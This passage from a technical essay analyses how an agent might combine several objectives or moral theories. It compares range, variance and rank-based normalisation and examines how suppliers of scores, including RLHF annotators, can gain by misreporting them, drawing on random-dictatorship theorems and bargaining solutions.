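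This growth can change what the agent does. Suppose objective 2 prefers the other option in X, and one of the options in Y, by one point each, and the weights are 0.4 for objective 1 and 0.6 for objective 2. Before the agent considers the ink, the objectives' standard deviations are 0.25 and 0.354. Dividing each weight by its standard deviation gives 0.4/0.25 = 1.60 for objective 1 and 0.6/0.354 = 1.70 for objective 2, so the agent chooses objective 2's option in X. Once the agent distinguishes the two colours, the standard deviations fall to 0.177 and 0.306, and the agent chooses objective 1's option, by 2.26 to 1.96.

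This effect, unlike that of the letterboxes, has no upper limit. If the agent can distinguish a hundred shades of ink in world X, objective 1's normalised scores grow tenfold. A random policy makes a separate choice for each shade, and over a hundred shades the good and bad choices nearly cancel out. Almost all policies then have middling scores on objective 1, so variance normalisation magnifies the small differences between them. An agent can't avoid this by ignoring irrelevant details, because someone first has to decide which details are irrelevant, and every real situation contains countless details that might be.

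### Armstrong's comparison

*Intertheoretic utility comparison simple theory* turns these cases into conditions. "Utility reflection" requires an objective and its opposite to get the same scale. "Cloning indifference" requires that duplicate options make no difference. "Weak irrelevance" covers the case where the ink colour is the only thing the agent might learn, and "strong irrelevance" covers the case where there are other possible observations, like world Y above. Armstrong's results for five rules are as follows.

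| Rule | Utility reflection | Cloning indifference | Weak irrelevance | Strong irrelevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | satisfied | satisfied | satisfied | satisfied |
| Maximum to mean | violated | violated | satisfied | satisfied |
| Mean to minimum | violated | violated | satisfied | satisfied |
| Variance | satisfied | violated | satisfied | violated |
| MD | satisfied | violated | violated | violated |

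Variance satisfies weak irrelevance because a detail that splits everything the agent might face halves every objective's variance, so the variances keep the same relative sizes. MD fails even this condition because how much it shrinks depends on how an objective's scores are distributed.

Range normalisation satisfies all four conditions, but the reason is not entirely to its credit. It is unaffected by duplicates and ink because it ignores everything between the best and worst options, which is also why it gave the ban on lying so much power over Sophie. The conditions test only for changes that leave the extremes alone, and not for the addition of options worse than all the others. (Ecoffet and Lehman gave their software agents a doomsday button to test the effect of such options.)

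Practical considerations favour normalising by variance. A commenter on *Intertheoretic utility comparison* points out that an agent usually cannot list all its policies, and that if a rule relies on such a list, someone could exploit it by choosing which policies to include. The commenter would prefer a rule that works with random samples, and thinks some form of variance is probably best for that. A random sample gives an unbiased estimate of the variance, provided the variance is finite, whereas the gap between the best and worst scores in a sample can understate the true range but never overstate it.

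### Would an uneven measure repair variance?

The cases in the table where variance fails depend on counting every policy equally. Armstrong's symmetry condition, that relabelling the options must not matter, makes this the natural default. The reader who objected to impossible outcomes also rejects symmetry, arguing that real policies have an internal structure that arbitrary relabelling destroys. A policy specifies what to do after each observation, and only some policies respond to the ink.

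An uneven measure can use this structure. If policies drawn from the measure tend to act the same way on red as on blue, their scores for the two colours have some correlation *r*, and the split multiplies the variance by (1 + *r*)/2. With separate random choices, *r* is 0 and the variance halves. If the measure includes only policies that ignore the ink, *r* is 1 and the variance stays the same. Armstrong mentions weighting policies by their complexity, and a measure that favours simple policies would raise *r* without anyone having to list the irrelevant details. This would reduce the distortion, but removing it would require giving no weight to policies that react to the ink. Those policies could not be excluded in advance if the ink might matter under some theory.

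The earlier sections described handling duplicates by giving each option a size. In the interview *Will MacAskill on normative uncertainty*, MacAskill explains that "drinking tea tomorrow" takes up more of the space of possibilities than drinking it with the left hand at 3 p.m. This makes sense when one option contains the other, but it doesn't establish how much larger the first is, or how drinking tea compares in size with telling a lie. In *Normative uncertainty and social choice*, Tarsney (2019) doubts that any natural measure would keep the Borda rule from depending on irrelevant empirical features of a decision. He proposes the McKelvey uncovered set, a voting method that needs no measure and selects every option that no other option defeats in a strong sense.

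Another approach derives the measure from the objectives themselves. Nehring (2018), in *Ordinally Efficient and Reliable Social Choice*, starts from a severe failure of the Borda rule. Adding enough suitably chosen dominated options, each worse for everyone than some other option, can make any Pareto-efficient option win. He instead weights each option used as a comparison by the share of people who rank it first, so dominated options get no weight.

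Nehring's rule fixes the problem in the previous section's example, where the ranking A, B, C had 60 per cent of the weight and B, C, A had 40 per cent. The ordinary Borda rule switched from A to B when C appeared. Under Nehring's rule, the comparison weights are 0.6 for A, 0.4 for B and 0 for C. A beats B by a margin of 0.2, so A scores 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 and B scores −0.2 × 0.6 = −0.12. A stays ahead, and adding more options like C makes no difference.

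A commenter on Armstrong's essay made a similar suggestion for variance, which was to pick theories at random and measure the variance over their favourite policies. In the letterbox example, the eight copies would share the weight of objective 1's favourite, so the two objectives would keep equal scales. The ink would also stop mattering if each theory's favourite policy ignored it.

The drawback is that the scale now depends on the other theories and on the agent's credence in them. Suppose three theories favour options *a*, *b* and *c* respectively. The first scores them 1, 0.9 and 0, and the second scores them 0, 1 and 0. With equal credence in all three theories, a unit on the first theory is worth about 1.05 units on the second. If the credences shift to 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, it is worth about 1.73, because *c*, which the first theory scores 0, has lost most of its weight. New moral arguments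 would therefore keep changing the exchange rate between theories, which is the instability that the fundamental prior was meant to prevent.

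## Misreporting when the other objectives are known

The rules described so far use every objective's scores as reported. But someone who supplies those scores and cares what the agent does may gain more from reporting false scores than true ones.

Several parties in or around a single agent could be in this position. The people or groups whose preferences the agent combines can misstate them, as when each department of a government rates the options before a joint decision. A reward model passes on whatever people exaggerated in the data, though it has no aims of its own. Training can also produce unplanned exaggeration if it rewards one component of an agent for advancing one objective, as in experiments where software agents vote on behalf of moral theories.

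Misreporting seems not to be a problem when the agent knows what a moral theory says, because the agent can score the options itself. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) describes maximising expected choice-worthiness as a voting system in which strategic voting is not allowed, and one can simply stipulate this when the voters are imaginary. But this works only while the agent can work out the scores independently. Someone who asks a committed Kantian how bad a lie is, and plans to weigh the answer against other people's, depends on the Kantian's report. A developer who learns an objective from people's choices has the same problem, because those choices are the only evidence of what the objective is.

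### What a liar needs to know

Informed misreporting means misstating an objective with knowledge of the other objectives. Uninformed misreporting relies on knowledge of the rule alone. (Owen Cotton-Barratt calls informed misreporting "tactical voting" and uninformed misreporting "strategic voting".)

The difference matters because the same misreport can succeed or backfire. In the table, objective 1 has 45 per cent of the weight, and objective 2, which has two possible versions, has 55 per cent. All scores already run from 0 to 1.

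| Option | Objective 1 | Objective 2, version X | Objective 2, version Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 0.8 | 1 | 0.7 |

With honest scores and range normalisation, C wins against either version. Suppose whoever supplies objective 1 instead scores C at 0. Against version X, C's total falls from 0.91 to 0.55 and A wins with 0.89, so the liar gets their favourite. Against version Y, C falls from 0.745 to 0.385 and B, the liar's worst option, wins with 0.55.

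*Settling the Score* (Elkind, Greger and colleagues, 2023) studies groups that divide a budget, or the hours of a conference, by combining everyone's proposed division. It argues that immunity to misreporting matters more in a family or a small organisation, where people know each other well, than at a conference, where attendees can hardly predict what others want. A single agent may be closer to the family, because it often has only a few objectives and anyone who can read its specification may know them all.

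### The rules that no lie can beat

In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved a theorem about voting rules that pick one winner from people's rankings without using chance. If at least three options can win, such a rule either rewards misreporting in some situation or always gives one particular voter their first choice.

Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, asked whether lotteries would help. In his schemes, voters rank a finite set of options without ties, and the rankings determine each option's probability of winning. A scheme is strategyproof if no voter can raise their expected utility by submitting a false ranking, whatever the others submit and whatever utilities lie behind the voter's true ranking.

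Two simple schemes pass this test. One draws a ballot at random and picks its top option. The other draws two options at random and holds a majority vote between them, so a false ranking can only help the option the voter likes less. Gibbard proved that every strategyproof scheme is a lottery over schemes in which either only one voter's ballot affects the result or only two fixed options can win. If there are at least three options and the scheme never picks an option that everyone ranks below the same alternative, it must be a random dictatorship, in which each voter has a fixed probability of deciding alone.

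Range and variance normalisation use strengths of preference as well as rankings, but Hylland showed in an unpublished 1980 paper that this extra information does not help prevent misreporting. *Strategy-proof Cardinal Decision Schemes* (Dutta, Peters and Sen, 2005) gives a simpler proof, with a faulty step that Dutta and colleagues repaired in 2008. The theorem assumes that there are at least three options and that people may report any utilities that give 0 to their worst option and 1 to a single best one. It also assumes unanimity, meaning that an option that is everyone's favourite wins for certain. Under these conditions, a rule is strategyproof if and only if it is a random dictatorship.

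The proof begins with two people, Ann and Bob, where Bob likes Ann's favourite almost as much as his own. Bob could get Ann's favourite for certain by claiming to share it, so an honest report must give him something about as good, and nearly all the probability has to go to the two favourites. The split between the favourites cannot depend on Ann's ratings of the other options, or she would submit whichever ratings gave her the larger share. The rest of the proof extends this fixed split to all other reports and to larger groups.

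Every rule that normalises objectives and adds them up is Pareto efficient, so it satisfies unanimity. If more than one objective can affect the result, no such rule is a random dictatorship. Someone can therefore gain by misreporting under range, variance and Borda scoring, and changing the measure of spread cannot prevent it. *Continuous Cardinal Incentive Compatible Mechanisms are Ordinal* (Ehlers, Majumdar and colleagues, 2014) shows that any voting rule that meets a mild continuity condition and gives voters no reason to lie must ignore how strong their preferences are.

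A different kind of ballot doesn't help either. Gibbard (1978), *Straightforwardness of Game Forms with Lotteries as Outcomes*, extended his theorem from rankings to any finite set of moves voters might make. Ties make the problem worse. Under an absolute ban on lying, for example, all honest options are equally good, so there is no single favourite. According to *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (2015), no way of extending random dictatorship to such preferences is both efficient and strategyproof.

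### An option worth 99 out of 100

Suppose option A is worth 100 on objective 1 and 0 on objective 2, option B is worth the reverse, and option C is worth 99 on both. Range and variance normalisation both pick C unless one objective has more than 99 per cent of the weight. A random dictatorship never picks C, because C is not the best option on either objective. If both objectives are equally likely to be chosen as dictator, the expected score on each is only 50. Dutta and colleagues give an example with a thousand people who all have different favourites and the same second choice, which has no chance of winning.

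Honest rules give up C because a liar could easily defeat it. If objective 1 has 51 per cent of the weight, its supplier can score C at 0, making the totals 51 for A, 49 for B and about 48.5 for C. The liar gains one point by getting A instead of C, and objective 2 loses 99.

Both sides would rather have C for certain than an even chance of A or B, so the lottery is inefficient even though each possible outcome is efficient. Gibbard showed that, with three or more options, a strategyproof scheme that never produces such a lottery must have one permanent dictator.

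There are exceptions if the rule doesn't have to be immune to lying by every voter. Lederer (2025), in *Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions*, describes a rule that picks an option for certain if all but *k* voters rank it first, and otherwise draws a voter at random. Nobody gains by lying if their favourite beats their second choice by at least *k* times as much as the second choice beats the worst option. But he also proves that little improvement is possible for voters who are nearly indifferent between their top two, which is when a compromise is most valuable. For people like those in the example, who lose 1 point between first and second choice and 99 between second and third, an efficient rule can guarantee an option a probability at most about two percentage points above its share of first places.

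### A parliament that bargains first

Newberry and Ord try to combine the fairness of a lottery with room for compromise. They develop an idea of Nick Bostrom's, an imaginary parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to the agent's credence in it. Under "proportional chances voting", an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. If all delegates voted for their favourites, this would be a random dictatorship. But the delegates may make deals before they vote, and in the example both sides do better by agreeing on C, which is worth 99 to each instead of an expected 50. Even a small minority can bargain, since each vote it moves changes the odds.

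Bargaining also brings back a reason to lie. Suppose each side has 50 delegates and side 1 claims that C is worth only 20 to it. It offers to cast 10 votes for C and 40 for A if side 2 casts all its votes for C. Side 2 expects 0.6 × 99 = 59.4 points, more than 50, so it has reason to accept. Side 1 really expects 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 99 = 99.4 points, slightly more than from an honest agreement, while side 2 expects 39.6 points fewer.

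In the version that Newberry and Ord prefer, the delegates bargain as if a lottery will follow, but the agent then picks the option with the most votes. This lie would then fail, because C has 60 of the 100 votes. They introduce the change to keep unpopular options from winning, not to prevent misreporting. They think one could simply stipulate that delegates don't misreport, which is possible for imaginary delegates but not for real people or trained components.

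### Bargaining by formula

Bargaining theory replaces the delegates' negotiations with a formula. It measures each party's gain from a default point, which is what happens if the parties make no deal. The Nash solution picks the outcome with the largest product of gains. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution expresses each gain as a share of the most that party could gain, and picks the outcome at which the shares are equal and as high as possible.

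In *Gains from trade*, Armstrong proposes a "mutual-worth" solution, which resembles the willingness-to-pay scales described earlier. It scales each party's utility to be 0 at the default and 1 if that party controls all the other's decisions, and the parties choose the outcome with the highest sum. His example is a trade between a galactic republic and a slug that owns one leaf. The republic would gain only a leaf from controlling the slug, so the scaling magnifies the republic's utility enormously, and the slug's preferences hardly count.

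Commenters found that the rule can produce odd results. Suppose Alice and Carol both value resources at a constant rate and Alice has slightly more of them. Carol would gain more from control than Alice would, so the rule shrinks Carol's scale more and Alice gets everything. Alice should therefore refuse a gift to both of them if it would leave Carol slightly richer than her.

*Even with default points, systems remain exploitable* (Armstrong, 2013) shows that under all three formulas, someone who knows everyone's preferences can force any admissible outcome that is not a lottery, by claiming that all the other outcomes are so bad that they are no longer admissible. An outcome is admissible under the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions if both parties prefer it to the default, and under the mutual-worth solution if its sum of utilities is higher than the default's.

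| Outcome | Value to the liar | Value to the honest party | True product of gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| P | 70 | 70 | 2,500 |
| Q | 90 | 30 | 700 |
| R | 30 | 90 | 700 |

With honest reports, the Nash solution is P. If the liar reports both P and R as worth less than 20, only Q seems better than the default for both parties. The liar then gets 90 instead of 70, and the honest party gets 30. If the parties can also agree on lotteries, the lie has to be bigger, because a mixture of P and Q may still look attractive. In this example, the liar must report P as worth −190 or less and R as worth −330 or less.

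Lying takes more care under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which picks only outcomes that appear to give both sides the same fraction of their largest possible gain. Q gives the honest party 10 of a possible 70 points, so the liar must make Q look like a seventh of the liar's own largest gain. The liar can do this by claiming that their favourite outcome is one the honest party would never accept. Fixing the default point from outside does not prevent any of these lies, because none of them involves changing it.

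### Choosing from a menu

*Lying in negotiations* (Armstrong, 2014) extends the argument to every bargaining solution that depends only on the default point and the two parties' utilities. A liar who knows the honest party's utilities can get any outcome that the honest party would reach with some possible partner, by claiming to have that partner's preferences. The choice of bargaining rule therefore only determines which outcomes the liar can choose from.

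This is almost true by definition, and it doesn't mean that lying always helps. Under a random dictatorship, the liar can name any option to be chosen if they are drawn, but their best choice is their real favourite. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) gives a general condition. A rule is strategyproof exactly when an honest report always gets a party the option it likes best from a menu that its report cannot change. The three bargaining solutions are so exploitable because their menus contain every admissible outcome, while an honest report selects a compromise.

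The same idea shows how exposed the normalisation rules are. Suppose a liar supplies an objective with weight *w*, less than one half, and one honest party supplies the rest. Under range normalisation, the liar's best way to make an option win is to score it 1 and everything else 0. This works if the honest party's normalised score for that option is above

*(1 − 2w) / (1 − w)*

With 45 per cent of the weight, the liar can force any option that the honest party scores above 0.18. The threshold rises to 0.75 with 20 per cent of the weight and to about 0.99 with 1 per cent, so a liar with little weight can't do much damage.

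Variance normalisation offers less protection against this lie. If there are a hundred equally likely options and the liar scores one of them 1 and the rest 0, the standard deviation is just under 0.1. After normalisation, the liar's chosen option is about ten units above the others. If the honest party scores half the options 0 and half 1, its best and worst options are only two units apart. A liar with 17 per cent of the weight can then force the choice of any option. However, the liar loses all influence over choices among the other 99 options, so the lie suits someone who knows exactly which option will matter.

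### When everyone lies

If both parties to a bargain use Armstrong's method, each rejects everything except its own favourite. Unless they share a favourite, no outcome appears better than the default for both, so they get the default. In the example, each gets 20 instead of 70. Armstrong suggests finding out the other party's true utilities, for instance by inspecting its code or its history, and refusing to deal with parties who make this difficult. Another remedy is to hide one's own utilities, so that the other party can only misreport without knowing them.

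Economists get milder results when they limit what people may claim. Kıbrıs (2002), in *Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining*, studies people who trade goods and may report any utilities that never fall as goods increase and never favour risk. He first reviews the case in which everyone's preferences between goods are public, so people can lie only about their attitude to risk. The Nash solution gives more to the person who is less averse to risk. If one person values money at a constant rate and another values it by the square root of the amount, the first gets £60 of a £90 total and the second gets £30. Claiming to be less averse to risk is the best strategy whatever the other person does, so both claim as little aversion as the rules allow, and each gets £45.

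If people can also lie about which goods they prefer, no single report is best against everything the others might say. Kıbrıs looks for equilibria, where nobody gains by changing only their own report. In some of these equilibria, everyone reports a constant value per unit for each good. With two people, these equilibria lead to the allocations a competitive market would produce from people's true preferences, apart from a technical restriction. Kıbrıs extends this to larger groups, provided everyone would rather have some of every good than go without even one, and proves a similar result for public goods.

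Mutual lying therefore doesn't have to end at the default. But Kıbrıs's result covers only one kind of equilibrium, and other outcomes can leave everyone worse off than necessary. The result also depends on restricting reports, because someone who must report that more is better cannot claim that a larger share of everything is worse than the default. To restrict reports this way, an agent's designer would have to know something about each objective beforehand.

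### Annotators who want a say

Developers of language models face the same problem if their annotators care what the model will say. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that annotators may be strategic or ideologically motivated, and describes payments as one way to encourage honest feedback. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that contributors who understand the rule can influence the result through the labels and comparisons they provide.

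In the Borda example from the section on ranks, 60 per cent of annotators rank A, B, C and 40 per cent rank B, C, A, so the reward model gives B the highest score. If the larger group falsely reports A, C, B, then A wins with 1.2 points, against 1.0 for C and 0.8 for B. But if the smaller group had ranked C, B, A, the same lie would have made C, the larger group's last choice, win with 1.4 points. A would have won if the larger group had reported honestly.

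*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies *k* annotators whose rewards are weighted sums of a response's features. The developers want the highest average reward across annotators. Two existing training methods for diverse preferences give annotators a reason to misreport. With one, a single liar can make the result almost arbitrarily bad by pretending to care about a feature that matters to nobody. But any method that never gives annotators a reason to misreport achieves, in the worst case, at most 1/*k* of the best possible average reward, or a tenth with ten annotators.

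Their own method replaces the average of the annotators' preferences with the median, feature by feature. Someone who wants more of a feature than the median annotator cannot raise the median by exaggerating. Some gain from lying remains because the developers must estimate preferences from limited data. Halving the bound on that gain takes four times as many comparisons per annotator. The method avoids the 1/*k* limit only by assuming that a model can vary every feature independently within fixed bounds. The developers would then never have to trade one feature against another, which is the problem a common scale is meant to solve.

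The median has a drawback even when there is a correct answer to find. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) considers a platform that learns over time which workers to trust. Under a standard scheme for adjusting their weights, workers can gain weight by exaggerating. The median removes that incentive but never relies fully on the most accurate worker, so its average loss does not shrink to zero however long the platform runs. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* instead allows some gain from lying but limits it, for groups that care only about the probability of their first choice and so place no value on any other option, even one worth 99 out of 100.

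Wojtowicz and colleagues are more optimistic. They show how to build a random dictatorship into a single model, which answers each question as a randomly drawn person would, exactly or to any desired accuracy. In their setting, where each question has two possible answers and people's utilities add up across questions, other rules are also strategyproof, such as a separate majority vote on each question. Ordinary training on pooled comparisons also becomes strategyproof if annotators choose without random error and the mix of questions is the same in use as in training. But this depends on the model answering at random in proportion to the votes. If developers train it to always give the answer with the highest reward, lies like the one in the Borda example can again help the annotators who tell them.

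In Wojtowicz and colleagues' model, there is no upper limit on how much random dictatorship can lose, because a large majority with a weak preference can usually override a few people with a strong one. This pattern did not arise in four sets of real choices, about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot responses, and the rule lost only a limited share of the best achievable total utility. To calculate that total, they needed a common scale for everyone's utilities. They estimated each person's utilities from that person's choices with the Bradley–Terry model, which treats people who choose more consistently as having stronger preferences.

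## Misreporting when the other objectives and the options are unknown

The lies in the previous section depended on knowing how the other objectives scored the options. A supplier, meaning whoever reports an objective's scores to the agent, often lacks that knowledge and may not know which options will come up. The supplier can still work out from the rule which report does best on average. Under most of the rules described so far, that report is a lie. Variance normalisation and the Borda rule are the exceptions, provided the supplier has no reason to expect one option to do better than another.

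Ecoffet and Lehman say that a voting system with a quadratic cost, such as their version of variance voting, is immune to uninformed misreporting "under certain assumptions", but not to informed misreporting. They credit Owen Cotton-Barratt, who wrote the manuscript *Geometric reasons for normalising variance to aggregate preferences* (2013), but they do not list the assumptions. The derivation here is a reconstruction adapted from the proof of the voting-power theorem in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, not Cotton-Barratt's own proof.

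### From near-ties to a covariance

Let *u* be an objective's true scores and *v* the scores its supplier reports, after the rule has rescaled them. The supplier does not know the total weighted score that the other objectives give each option. As in the voting-power theorem, assume that these totals vary smoothly, that relabelling the options would not change the totals' probabilities, and that the objective's weight is small compared with how much the totals vary.

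The report then matters only when two options are nearly tied for first place. Suppose the report scores A higher than B. By the same reasoning as in the theorem, the probability that it lifts A past a narrowly leading B is proportional to the reported difference, *v*(A) − *v*(B). If that happens, the supplier gains the true difference, *u*(A) − *u*(B). The expected gain from this pair is therefore proportional to

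*(v(A) − v(B)) × (u(A) − u(B))*

If the report puts the pair in the wrong order, the product is negative and the supplier loses on average.

Since every pair is equally likely to be nearly tied at the top, the total gain is proportional to the sum of these products over all pairs. For *n* options, that sum equals *n*² times the covariance of *v* and *u*:

*cov(v, u) = (1/n) Σ (vᵢ − mean of v)(uᵢ − mean of u)*

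In the voting-power theorem, the report and the truth are the same, so this covariance is the variance. If we keep them separate, we can look for the report with the highest gain.

A covariance is the product of two standard deviations and a correlation. The supplier can't change the standard deviation of *u*, but can try to submit a report with a larger standard deviation, even if it matches the truth less well. Variance normalisation prevents this by giving every report the same standard deviation. The supplier can then raise the covariance only by raising the correlation, which is already 1 for an honest report. The other scales fix a different measure of spread, so a supplier can often increase the standard deviation enough to outweigh the weaker correlation.

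### The best report under each rule

Suppose an objective scores four options 10, 7, 1 and 0. The mean is 4.5, the deviations from it are 5.5, 2.5, −3.5 and −4.5, and the variance is 17.25. An honest supplier's gain is 17.25 divided by the rule's measure of spread. The table compares this gain with that of the best report, whose scores are shown after the rule has rescaled them.

| Rule | Best report | Gain from honesty | Gain from best report | Advantage of lying |
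|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1.73 | 2.00 | 16% |
| Variance | the true scores | 4.15 | 4.15 | none |
| MADAM | 4, 0, 0, 0 | 4.31 | 5.50 | 28% |
| MD | 2, 2, 0, 0 | 3.83 | 4.00 | 4% |
| Maximum to mean | 0, 0, 0, −4 | 3.14 | 4.50 | 43% |
| Mean to minimum | 4, 0, 0, 0 | 3.83 | 5.50 | 43% |
| Borda | 3, 2, 1, 0 (the true ranking) | 4.50 | 4.50 | none |

Each rule has its own unit, so the gains are comparable within a row but not between rows.

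Under range normalisation, raising an option's score helps the supplier if the option is better than the mean and hurts the supplier if it is worse. Scores must stay between 0 and 1, so the best report gives 1 to every option above the mean and 0 to every option below it.

MADAM normalisation limits the total distance of the scores from their median. Moving an option's score by one unit helps the supplier more the further the option's true score is from the mean, so the supplier should move only the furthest option, as far as the limit allows, and give the others equal scores. Here the furthest option is the best one, so the supplier should raise its score. If it were the worst, the supplier should lower its score instead.

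For MD, one can build any report out of steps, each of which gives the same bonus to all the options above some line. The gains from the steps add up, and so do their contributions to the mean absolute difference. The supplier therefore does best with a single step, with the line placed where the average true score above it exceeds the average below it by the most. This gap is 7.33 with one option above the line, 8 with two and 6 with three, so the best report gives the top two options one score and the bottom two a lower one.

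The two one-sided scales invite the largest exaggeration in this example. Maximum-to-mean scaling limits only how far the average lies below the top score. The supplier can score every option but the worst equally and use the whole allowance to veto the worst. Mean-to-minimum scaling leads to the opposite lie, which puts everything on the favourite. The advantage of lying is the same in both cases because the ratio of the best gain to the honest one is

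*(max u − mean u)(mean u − min u) / variance of u*

or 5.5 × 4.5 / 17.25 in the example.

The Borda rule fixes the points and lets the supplier choose only which option gets which. The supplier does best by ranking the options honestly, because the sum of products is largest when the best option gets the most points, the second best the next most, and so on. The points 3, 2, 1 and 0 have a correlation of 0.97 with the true scores, so the ranking gives the supplier 97 per cent of what a full report with the same variance would.

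The advantage of misreporting depends on the objective. If an objective has many evenly spaced scores, the best misreport beats honesty by about 50 per cent under both range and MADAM, triples the gain under the one-sided scales, and gains nothing under MD. If an objective has only two levels, as an absolute ban on lying does, honesty is best on all these scales, because the scores are already as extreme as they can usefully be.

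### Why no other scale works

Ecoffet and Lehman's quadratic cost gives one way to understand the result. Imagine that a supplier buys scores from a fixed budget and pays the square of each score's distance from the mean. The cost of moving a score slightly further from the mean is proportional to its current distance, while the benefit is proportional to the option's true distance. The supplier spends the budget best when the ratio of this benefit to this cost is the same for every option, which happens when the reported distances are proportional to the true ones.

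There is also a geometric explanation. The gain is a linear function of the report, so the best report is the point of the permitted set furthest in the direction of the true scores. Under range normalisation, the permitted reports form a cube, and the furthest point is usually a corner, which is a report that uses only 0 and 1. Under variance normalisation, they form a sphere, whose furthest point in any direction lies exactly in that direction.

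With three or more options, the standard deviation is the only measure of spread that makes honesty best for every objective, among measures that double when all the differences between scores double. Suppose two objectives have the same standard deviation and a positive correlation *r* with each other. Someone whose true objective is the first could report the second instead. This multiplies their gain by *r*, because the report matches the truth less well, and by the ratio of the first objective's spread to the second's, because the rule now divides by the second's spread. For honesty to be best, the second spread must therefore be at least *r* times the first. The same argument with the objectives swapped shows that the first must be at least *r* times the second.

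A long chain of small changes can connect any two objectives with the same standard deviation. With enough steps, the correlations between neighbours are so close to 1 that their product is also arbitrarily close to 1. The measure must therefore give both objectives the same spread, so the rule is variance normalisation.

This argument for variance differs from the one based on equal say. The voting-power theorem led to variance or to MD, depending on how one defined influence. Someone who wants honest reports from uninformed suppliers has a reason to reject MD without having to settle how to define influence.

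### What voting theorists have found

Work on elections in which voters know nothing about each other supports the result for range normalisation. In approval voting, a voter gives each candidate either full marks or none. Ballester and Rey-Biel (2007), in *Sincere Voting with Cardinal Preferences*, show that the best approval ballot tends towards voting for every candidate whose utility is above the voter's average. The covariance formula gives the same best report under range normalisation, even though scores in between are allowed.

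*Preference Intensity Representation* explains why scores between 0 and 1 make so little difference. The paper covers voting rules that add up ballots, and calls a ballot extremal if it isn't like an abstention and no mixture of other ballots produces it. If two rules have the same extremal ballots up to scaling, they give voters the same strategic choices in large elections. Any report between 0 and 1 is a mixture of approval ballots, so range normalisation and approval voting are equivalent in this sense. The result does not hold for small electorates.

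If every supplier follows this advice, range normalisation turns into approval voting and no longer distinguishes an option worth 10 from one worth 7. The damage may be modest, since Lehtinen (2008) found relatively high total utility in simulated approval-voting elections, both when voters were sincere and when they maximised their expected utility.

The main distinction in *Does uncertainty lead to sincerity?* (Ballester and Rey-Biel, 2009) is between simple voting systems, which have one type of ballot, and complex ones, which have several. The Borda rule is simple because every ballot contains the same points in a different order. Without information about other voters, the best ballot in a simple system is sincere. In a complex system, the best ballot is not always sincere and may also depend on the number of voters.

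Under the Borda rule, honest reporting remains the supplier's best strategy even when its weight is large. If the supplier considers all options alike before voting, an option's chance of winning depends only on how many of the supplier's points it gets, and more points never reduce that chance. The supplier should therefore give the most points to the best option, whatever the objective's weight. Variance normalisation lacks this protection because it lets the supplier choose from a continuous range of reports.

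Kim (2013), in *Ordinal versus Cardinal Voting Rules*, proves a more general theorem of this kind. Kim assumes at least three options that are symmetric beforehand, voters whose preferences are independent, and no payments between voters. Under these assumptions, for any efficient rule based on rankings, there is a ranking-based rule that gives each voter the same expected utility as the efficient rule and no reason to lie if the others are honest. The efficient rules give each place in a ranking as many points as the option in that place is worth on average. If the middle of three options is worth 0.8 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, the points are 1, 0.8 and 0, rather than evenly spaced as in the Borda rule.

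Kim also shows that if voters are alike beforehand, a rule can use strengths of preference, give voters no reason to lie, and achieve higher total utility than any rule that uses only rankings. With three options, each voter gives the favourite 1 and the worst option 0, and chooses between two fixed scores for the middle one. The covariance formula implies that a voter with little influence should pick the higher score exactly when the middle option's utility is more than halfway from the worst option's to the favourite's. Allowing only two scores removes the incentive to exaggerate, but it loses detail that variance normalisation would keep. Variance normalisation, however, guarantees honesty only when each voter has little influence.

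### Honesty depends on even-handed ignorance

The positive results for rankings can fail when beliefs change slightly. *Ordinally Bayesian Incentive Compatible Voting Rules* (Majumdar and Sen, 2004) requires that honesty maximise every voter's expected utility, given the voter's beliefs and honest reports from everyone else. If voters consider all rankings equally likely, a large class of rules meets this requirement. For almost any other independent beliefs, only a dictatorship does. *Ordinal Bayesian incentive compatibility* (2020) finds a similar contrast in the random assignment of objects to people, where the requirement is easy to meet with exactly uniform beliefs but very restrictive if it must also hold for all nearby beliefs.

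These theorems concern whether any voter could gain by misreporting, not how much. Suppose three options are worth 10, 9.99 and 0 to a supplier with little influence, and the second is 1 per cent more likely than the first to be in a near-tie with the third. Under the Borda rule, the supplier should falsely rank the second option first, because extra points for it are slightly more likely to keep out the worst option. But the lie raises the expected gain by only about 0.2 per cent.

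Under variance normalisation, the best report also changes as soon as the beliefs become uneven, but only slightly. In the same example, the best lie beats honesty by about four parts in a million. A supplier can adjust a score by a tiny amount, whereas a ranking can only change by swapping two options. Majumdar and Sen's result rules out perfect honesty under realistic beliefs, but it doesn't show that a supplier can gain much by lying when its ignorance is nearly symmetric.

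### Decisions that come up more often than the scale assumes

A supplier may also be unsure which decisions the agent will face. Under broad variance normalisation, the agent sets an objective's scale by averaging its variance over possible decisions. Let *q* be a decision's probability in that average, and *p* the supplier's probability for the same decision.

A decision contributes *p* times the covariance of the reported and true scores to the supplier's expected gain. It also adds *q* times the reported variance to a total that the scale limits. The best report therefore multiplies the true differences in each decision by *p/q*. If the supplier's expectations about the decisions match those built into the scale, all these ratios are 1 and honesty is best. This happens when nobody knows beforehand what the objectives can achieve and everyone has the same expectations about the options.

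A supplier who knows how often each kind of decision will come up can gain by misreporting. Suppose there are two kinds of decision, and the objective's scores have a standard deviation of 3 in the first and 1 in the second. The scale treats the two as equally likely, but the supplier knows the first will come up 90 per cent of the time. The best report multiplies the first stake by 1.8 and the second by 0.2, so the reported stakes are 5.4 and 0.2. This makes the first decision look 27 times as important as the second, when it is really three times as important, but the expected gain rises only from 3.67 to 3.82, about 4 per cent.

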